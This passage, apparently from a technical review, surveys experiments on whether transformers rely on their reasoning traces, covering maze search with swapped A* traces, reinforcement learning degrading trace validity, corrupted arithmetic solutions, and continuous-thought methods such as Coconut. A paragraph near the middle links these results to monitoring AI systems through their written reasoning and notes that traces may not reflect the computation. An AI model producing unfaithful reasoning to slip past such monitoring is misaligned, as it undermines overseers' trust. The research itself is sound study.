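| Scattered walls | Drunkard's walk | 52.9% | 9.2% | 37.9% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | 45.6% | 10.6% | 43.8% |

Valmeekam and colleagues stress the middle column because a model that depended on its search should never reach a correct plan through an invalid search. But the numbers in that column are small, especially for the Wilson model, and some of the invalid traces may contain only one error in hundreds of lines.

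The Wilson model more often gave a wrong plan after a sound search than a right plan with an invalid trace. In 8.2% of its answers, the trace broke no search rule, but the plan differed from the route the trace had found. Most of these plans must have been wrong, because right plans with invalid traces made up less than 3% of its answers. The model apparently often fails to work out the route from the list of explored cells.

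The link between plans and traces weakened on harder mazes. Another model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in this range, and 87.9% of its correct plans came with a valid trace. On mazes whose traces needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, these figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism. The drop in plan accuracy is good evidence for this, but the drop in trace validity is weaker evidence. These traces have around 850 lines each, so an average of one mistake every 1,300 lines would invalidate about half of them.

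### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the content of the traces matters by shuffling them between problems. Each maze kept its own correct plan but was paired with the A* trace of an unrelated maze, with a different start and goal. The table shows the share of correct plans.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Scattered walls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
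| Wilson, plan only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The swapped models never wrote a valid trace. They wrote searches of some other maze, which usually failed as soon as the checker compared them with the real maze. Swapped traces kept their advantage on mazes with scattered walls when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights and when they reshuffled the traces. The researchers don't report a plan-only model for those mazes, so they establish a benefit over training without traces only for the Wilson mazes.

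In the swapped data, nothing in a trace depends on the maze in the prompt. A model that has learned these data well therefore writes traces that carry no information about the maze it was given, and must compute the route in its hidden states.

The same paper reports a less striking result for a pretrained language model, Qwen3-8B. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with correct traces, swapped traces or plans only, writing the traces as English sentences. All three versions solved at least 98% of new Wilson mazes. On depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, the model solved 99.3% with correct traces, 78.2% with plans only and 76.6% with swapped traces. On drunkard's-walk mazes, it solved 61.5% with plans only, 53.4% with correct traces and 38.1% with swapped traces. Swapped traces gave no clear benefit over plans alone, and correct traces helped a lot on depth-first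 mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as largely consistent with their main experiment. They suggest that Qwen may already have seen maze problems in its original training.

### Reinforcement learning improves plans, not traces

Language models that write long reasoning usually go through reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. Valmeekam and colleagues trained each of their models this way on another 10,000 mazes, using a method called GRPO. The model writes several attempts at each problem (16 here), and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. The table shows results on new mazes of the type the model had trained on.

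| Model | Right plans before | Right plans after | Right plans with a valid trace, before | The same, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97% | 98% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81% | 43% |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

Plan accuracy and trace validity diverge most clearly in the third row, where the model got better at planning while its traces got worse. The share of all mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, so the decline in traces was not only due to new correct plans with invalid traces.

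One possible reason is that the model learned to leave out trace lines that it didn't need. The reward depended only on the plan, so the model could drop these lines without penalty, much as Searchformer could under bootstrapping. Across all five test sets, the share of answers whose first error was closing a cell that the model had never created rose from 18% to 40%, and leaving out a "create" line produces this error. If omissions explain the increase, many of these traces are abbreviated searches rather than nonsense, but the published error counts don't separate omissions from invented cells.

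### Trace length and difficulty

Many researchers treat a long trace as a sign that a model is working harder on a harder problem. For mazes, they can compare the length of the model's trace with the length of A*'s trace, which is a measure of the maze's difficulty.

On new Wilson mazes, the lengths of the Wilson model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the lengths of A*'s traces. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, possibly because a few traces ran far too long. On mazes with scattered walls, both correlations were 0.02. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace length is largely unrelated to difficulty. But the model solved none of the scattered-wall mazes, so those correlations describe only failed attempts and don't show that length is uninformative on problems the model can solve.

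Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, gave the Wilson-trained model 100 grids with no walls. It solved only five, and on some it wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. They suggest that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

An empty grid is unfamiliar to this model, since a Wilson maze of this size has about 450 wall cells, all listed in the prompt. On an empty grid, every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal has the same total cost, so A* may explore the whole rectangle unless it breaks ties in favour of cells near the goal. But even exploring 900 cells wouldn't account for traces that never end. The experiment shows that the model did not learn a general search procedure, because such a procedure would work without walls.

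### Tasks on which the content matters more

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swapping experiment on school-style word problems. Two of the researchers had also worked on the maze experiments. A program generates each problem from a network of quantities that depend on one another, so another program can check every step of a solution. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23.

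| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped model had learned almost nothing useful about the longest problems. Its 81.7% average comes from short problems, which the model without traces solved at least as well. Irrelevant traces did not help here, whereas correct traces let the model solve problems it otherwise failed.

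Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes and word problems differ in how much work must be done in sequence. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same grid size, while each additional operation in a word problem may need the result of an earlier one. This fits what is known about transformers on graphs, where path merging covers long routes in few successive steps. But the mazes with longer A* traces might have been a closer match to the longer word problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues did not report results for a swapped model on those mazes.

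The scrambled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid. In these traces, the words and numbers in the first few sentences are jumbled, and the remaining sentences are intact. The checker rejects every such trace, yet light scrambling did not hurt the model's performance. The model could presumably work out the first few quantities in its hidden states and use the written steps for the rest.

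Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid one. Its traces were invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. About half of these traces failed only because they did not fit the problem, and most of those errors were harmless. Typically, the model used a wrong quantity that had the same value as the right one, or made a mistake that a later multiplication by zero cancelled. These traces failed the check but still contained most of the calculation.

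*Shape of Thought* (2025) compared training pretrained models on traces that ended in right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 48% after training on traces with right answers and 49% after training on traces with wrong ones. On Countdown, the number game from the previous section, it averaged 34% with right answers and 18% with wrong ones. The content of a trace may matter more on Countdown because the model has to try combinations and recognise the one that works. However, a wrong final answer is also a bad example for the model to learn from, whereas the swapped maze data always included the correct plan.

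Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, corrupted GSM8K solutions in 360 ways and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on them. Accuracy, counted as at least one right answer in two attempts, fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. Two-thirds of these versions also had wrong final answers, so bad reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop.

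GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60%, almost regardless of the corruption. Without fine-tuning first, it reached only 35.0%. Fine-tuning on eight three-line examples, all with wrong sums, was enough to reach 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly teach the model the form of a solution, and that reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. This is plausible for a model that already learned some arithmetic in its original training. It also means that a model first fine-tuned on wrong examples may still use what it writes by the end of training.

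### What the extra tokens might do

One explanation for the swapped mazes is that every trace token, whatever it is, gives the network another position at which to process the maze and store results. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues used commas in this way. But if the written tokens carry no information about the maze, they can't pass an intermediate result back through the first layer, so they add room for parallel work without allowing a longer sequence of steps. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jacob Pfau and colleagues that fits this account. Meaningless filler tokens could replace written reasoning almost completely on a task that splits into parallel parts, but they did not seem to help with step-by-step reasoning.

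The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model is evidence against this explanation, because it had the same extra positions but did not clearly benefit from them. Perhaps the traces help mainly during training. A swapped trace is still a correct search of some maze, so learning to predict it teaches a network trained from scratch about coordinates, neighbouring cells and distances. A pretrained model would need this training less. Predicting the edge list helped the star-graph models of Trainin and colleagues in a similar way. Putting the swapped trace after the plan would distinguish the two explanations, because the model would still learn from the trace but could no longer use its tokens to compute the plan.

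In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the pattern means. Their main evidence is an experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes in which Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Plan accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower when the two kinds were mixed.

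The published numbers allow a different explanation: the model may take its plan from the trace when the trace is relevant and use a weaker method when it isn't. With half the training traces swapped, the model solved 61.8% of the mazes, and 81.2% of its correct plans came with valid traces. So it solved about 50% of all mazes with a valid trace and 12% with an invalid one. If about half the traces it wrote were relevant, as in its training data, it solved nearly all the mazes where the trace was relevant and only about a quarter of the others. Accuracy would dip when only some of the traces are swapped because each method gets only part of the training data.

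Kambhampati and colleagues also propose that intermediate tokens work as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, the model would produce an addition A for which

P(solving T given T + A) > P(solving T given T alone),

and A would not need to make sense to a reader. This describes the benefit without explaining it. It also assumes that the addition suits the task, while a swapped trace has nothing to do with the maze. Pasting in an arbitrary trace should then work as well as letting the swapped model write its own, which would be easy to test.

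Su and colleagues shortened Dualformer's traces only by removing parts of them, and what remained was still true of the maze. The position paper nevertheless counts these as wrong traces that improve performance, and cites them as further support.

Models trained on correct traces may still use the search they write, at least in part. The results from the swapped models don't rule this out, because those are different networks with different training. They show only that a transformer can learn to solve these mazes without a relevant trace. The high share of valid traces in the Wilson model, the good results with correct traces on long word problems and Qwen's advantage on long corridors suggest some use. A direct test would be to change a line in the middle of a correct trace and check whether the plan changes to match.

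These results matter for proposals to monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues consider it unwise to depend on such monitoring for safety. Their experiments justify caution about assuming that a plausible trace records the model's computation. However, the experiments used small models trained from scratch and one fine-tuned language model, on mazes that a network can solve without a meaningful trace. On the long word problems, where the models needed the trace, its content mattered much more, though traces were still sometimes wrong.

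The experiments also don't rule out that the swapped models search. These models must find the route in their hidden states, which nobody has examined. On the loop-free mazes, backward chaining or dead-end filling would be enough to find it. Even on mazes with loops, where the swapped model solved 89%, any legal route counted as right, so the model never had to compare two routes and choose the shorter.

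## Graph search in continuous chains of thought

The models trained on swapped traces must find their routes without help from the traces they write. Other work gives a transformer extra steps in which it writes no tokens. A language model normally turns its last hidden vector, h, into a probability for every token, picks one token, and takes that token's embedding as its next input. With a *continuous thought*, it takes h itself as the next input.

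A vector of several hundred numbers can represent many nodes of a graph, while a written token can represent only one. A model that reasons in vectors could therefore follow every branch at a junction instead of picking one. Researchers have proved that a network can search this way, but they disagree about whether trained networks do.

### Coconut

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Training starts with the pretrained model GPT-2 and problems with written solutions. The model first learns to write every step. In stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k steps, and the model learns to write the rest. By the last stage, it writes only the answer. Training scores only the words after the thoughts, so it doesn't specify what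 a thought should contain.

Their graph task, ProsQA, uses sentences to describe a directed graph without cycles. "Alex is a grimpus" is an edge from Alex to grimpus, and "every grimpus is a rorpus" is an edge from grimpus to rorpus. The question names two concepts, and the model must say which one Alex can reach, in at most six steps. Guessing is right 50% of the time. The table also shows results on the school maths problems of GSM8K.

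| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answer only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut without the stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| The stages without thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| The stages with fixed "pause" tokens as thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |

Hao and colleagues examined the thoughts by making the model switch back to words after one or two of them and recording the probability it gave each possible next concept. In one example, the model divided the probability among the four concepts directly below Alex after one thought, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies below grimpus, another of the four, rather than below lempus. Across the test set, the probability was more spread out after the first thought than after the second. Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search,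 in which the model keeps several branches open and then drops the wrong ones.

However, any language model spreads its probability when it is unsure what comes next, so the spread doesn't show that the model explores several branches. The last two rows of the table are a bigger problem for this interpretation. On ProsQA, the staged training works almost as well without any thoughts. The staged training probably helps for the same reason that teacherless training helped on star graphs, which is that the first steps of the route are missing from the model's input. On GSM8K, by contrast, the thoughts added at least ten percentage points.

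### Taking the thoughts away

A model trained with thoughts might rely on them even if another model doesn't need them. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained their own Coconut models and removed the thoughts at test time. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA and from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, did the same on ProsQA with four pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and none lost more than one percentage point of accuracy.

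Aswal and colleagues also found the supposed signs of breadth-first search in a model trained through the same stages with fixed tokens in place of continuous thoughts. Its probabilities narrowed towards the right concepts in the same way. Another model, which had continuous thoughts but sometimes jumped to a different stage during training, showed the opposite pattern and still reached 96.0%. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule.

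Aswal and colleagues tested whether a model uses its thoughts when it has them and falls back on another method when it doesn't. They ran the model on one question and replaced some of its activations with those from a second question that had a different answer. Replacing the activations at the prompt largely recovered the second question's answer, but replacing them at every thought had no effect. The thoughts also hardly changed from one step to the next, although they would have to change if they stored a growing set of nodes.

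Aswal and colleagues amplified certain directions in the thoughts by up to a hundredfold. This changed some answers, and did so more often than amplifying random directions. They conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree, but such strong amplification gives little evidence about what the thoughts do in normal use.

When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues decoded the hidden states of a fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already the most likely concept before the first thought. They call this a shortcut, in which the model finds the answer in one forward pass and then copies it from thought to thought. The model may still follow the graph within that pass, because GPT-2's twelve layers are enough to cover six steps by backward chaining or path merging. These studies did not examine how the layers find the answer.

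In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped thoughts between questions in models of seven to eight billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, one Coconut model scored 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after it. Swapping written steps lowered the same base model's score from 62.8% to 43.4%. This is only indirect evidence about search, because many MMLU questions need little more than recall.

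### A set of nodes in one vector

Continuous thoughts can support search, even though these models failed to use theirs. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can use continuous thoughts to decide which of two nodes is reachable from a start node. It needs about D thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter.

Let u_v be the embedding of node v, and V_c the set of nodes within c steps of the start. The embeddings are at right angles to one another, so adding them together doesn't mix them up. After c steps, the thought is

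t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c,

where |V_c| is the number of nodes in the set. Zhu and colleagues call this sum a *superposition*.

The first layer copies the two nodes of each edge to a marker token that follows the edge in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at a node in its set and adds the node at the other end. A small network then removes weak signals from other nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. At the end, the model compares how strongly the two candidates are present in the last thought.

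For example, a graph could have six nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→C, B→D, D→E and F→C. The question is whether the start node, A, can reach E or F.

| Thoughts so far | Edges that start in the previous set | Nodes in the thought | Weight of each | Nodes that breadth-first search finds in this round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | A | 1 | A |
| 1 | A→B, A→C | A, B, C | 0.58 | B, C |
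| 2 | the same, B→C, B→D | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | D |
| 3 | the same, D→E | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 | E |

After three thoughts, E has a weight of 0.45 and F has none, so the answer is E. A model that wrote one node at a time might have gone from A to C, which is a dead end. The sets grow as in breadth-first search, except that the network follows the old edges again at every step. This doesn't change which nodes are in the set, because a node can't enter it twice.

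As in path merging, the continuous thought stores which nodes the search has reached but not the routes to them. This is only partly search, because the network follows every branch but doesn't build or rank plans.

Zhu and colleagues compare their result with the best they could find for written steps, in which a transformer of fixed depth uses on the order of n² steps for a graph of n nodes. Nobody has proved that it needs that many, and they list such a proof as future work. Far fewer steps may be enough if the network can grow with the graph, since Ma and Sojoudi's design writes out a depth-first search in only about 2n moves. The superposition network also has to grow, because its vectors need at least one number per node. The advantage of continuous thoughts is therefore greatest in graphs with many nodes and a small diameter, and it mostly disappears in a long chain.

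### What small networks learn

To test whether training produces this method, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps. Each node had its own token. In stage i, the model learned to name the ith node of the correct path after i thoughts. The trained model solved nearly all the questions, while two-layer models trained with written steps or with answers alone solved about 75%. A 12-layer model trained with written steps solved 83%.

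The first layer learned to copy each edge's nodes to the marker token, as in the proof. The table shows the second layer's average attention to different edges while it computed each thought. Each of the last two rows covers a subset of the edges in the row above it.

| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start at a node not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
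| Start at a reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Start at a node on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Lie on the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

In the first two steps, the model attends to reached edges far more than to other edges, much as the proof describes. By the fourth step, it mostly attends to the correct edge. The continuous thoughts are also more similar to the embeddings of reached nodes than to those of other nodes. The similarity is higher still for frontier nodes, which the search has only just reached, and highest for nodes on the correct path.

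The trained model favors the correct branch before its search reaches the goal. A pure breadth-first search would not, so the model must also use information about the candidates or some other clue in the graph. Zhu and colleagues suspected that it had learned this preference from the correct paths in its training data, so they trained another model to name a random frontier node at each stage. The second model was equally accurate, and its thoughts were similar.

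These measurements don't show whether the answer depends on the thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch in much the same way and then removing the thoughts. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% with two layers, and from 91.2% to 34.1% with twelve. With the thoughts left in place, the thoughts assigned most probability to the correct next node but a substantial share to its wrong neighbours.

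The drop is hard to interpret, though, because guessing between two candidates would give 50%. In this kind of training, a model with fewer thoughts learns to name an earlier node on the path, so removing the thoughts may make it name such a node instead of choosing between the candidates. Replacing the thoughts with those from another graph would avoid this problem. An even more specific test would be to remove a single node from a thought and check whether the model loses only the routes through that node.

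The twelve-layer result suggests that extra depth alone doesn't keep a model from using its continuous thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining does, because next-token prediction trains a model to settle on a single token in its last layers. However, their fine-tuned and from-scratch models also differed in how they were trained and how the questions were written.

Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and vectors of 768 numbers reached 96.0%, while one with twelve layers and vectors of 320 numbers reached 72.4%. The twelve-layer model did almost as well without thoughts as with them. These results fit the idea that a thought needs room for many nodes.

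*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) also tests continuous thoughts and staged training separately. A model with continuous thoughts scored 47.8% when trained on the hardest graph problems from the start, and a model without them scored 49.0% when trained on gradually harder problems. Unlike on ProsQA, a gradual curriculum without continuous thoughts was not enough, although the curriculum here made the problems harder instead of removing written steps.

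### How one path in training leads to several in a thought

The training data show one correct path per graph, so it isn't obvious why a thought would come to hold several. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on a single number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to an edge that starts at one of its nodes.

In the six-node graph, the correct path is A, B, D, E. After the first thought, the model holds A, B and C and has to predict D. Two edges lead from this set to C and one leads to D, so attention adds 2μ to the score of C and μ to the score of D. If we ignore a scaling factor and the weight that C already has, the model's probability for C is then e^μ times its probability for D. This ratio is about 3 if μ is 1 and about 150 if μ is 5.

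If μ is close to zero, the model can't distinguish nodes one step away from those farther off. Increasing μ helps at first by making nodes next to the set more likely than distant ones. If μ gets too large, the model assigns almost all the probability to C and makes a large error whenever the path goes through D. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, μ rises and then stays bounded when the model trains with continuous thoughts, so several branches keep comparable weights. In earlier analyses of transformers without continuous thoughts, similar quantities kept growing.

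The proof assumes that the first layer already copies the edges and that each earlier thought is a perfect superposition. It also replaces normal attention with simpler linear attention. It explains how the next step of the search can develop once the earlier steps work, but not why pretrained models do not use their continuous thoughts.

### Training each thought to hold specific tokens

Training a model on the content of its thoughts can stop it from ignoring them. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on ProsQA. Three, including Coconut, did about as well without thoughts as with them. The fourth, CoLaR, trains each thought to match an average of several written tokens, and its accuracy fell to about 50% without thoughts.

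CoLaR's dependence on its thoughts had a drawback. Cui and colleagues found that stronger supervision left less room for alternatives in a thought. They also found that thoughts could hold several candidates, but models often dropped some before exploring them properly. They therefore reject the comparison with breadth-first search.

In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this trade-off with *multiplexed tokens*. They divide a written solution into short spans and train each thought to predict a weighted mixture of all the tokens in one span. The weights depend on position, so the mixture preserves the order. If each weight is half the one before, the span A, B, A gives 5/7 to A and 2/7 to B, while B, A, A gives 3/7 to A and 4/7 to B. With equal weights, the two spans would produce the same mixture.

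If a span lists all the nodes on a search frontier, a single thought can hold the whole frontier. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that one such thought per round is enough to carry out breadth-first search, and report that their method beat other written and continuous methods on two search tasks. Because the training targets are mixtures of tokens, finding several nodes in a thought would be weaker evidence that the model discovered parallel search by itself than the same finding in the small networks trained on single paths.
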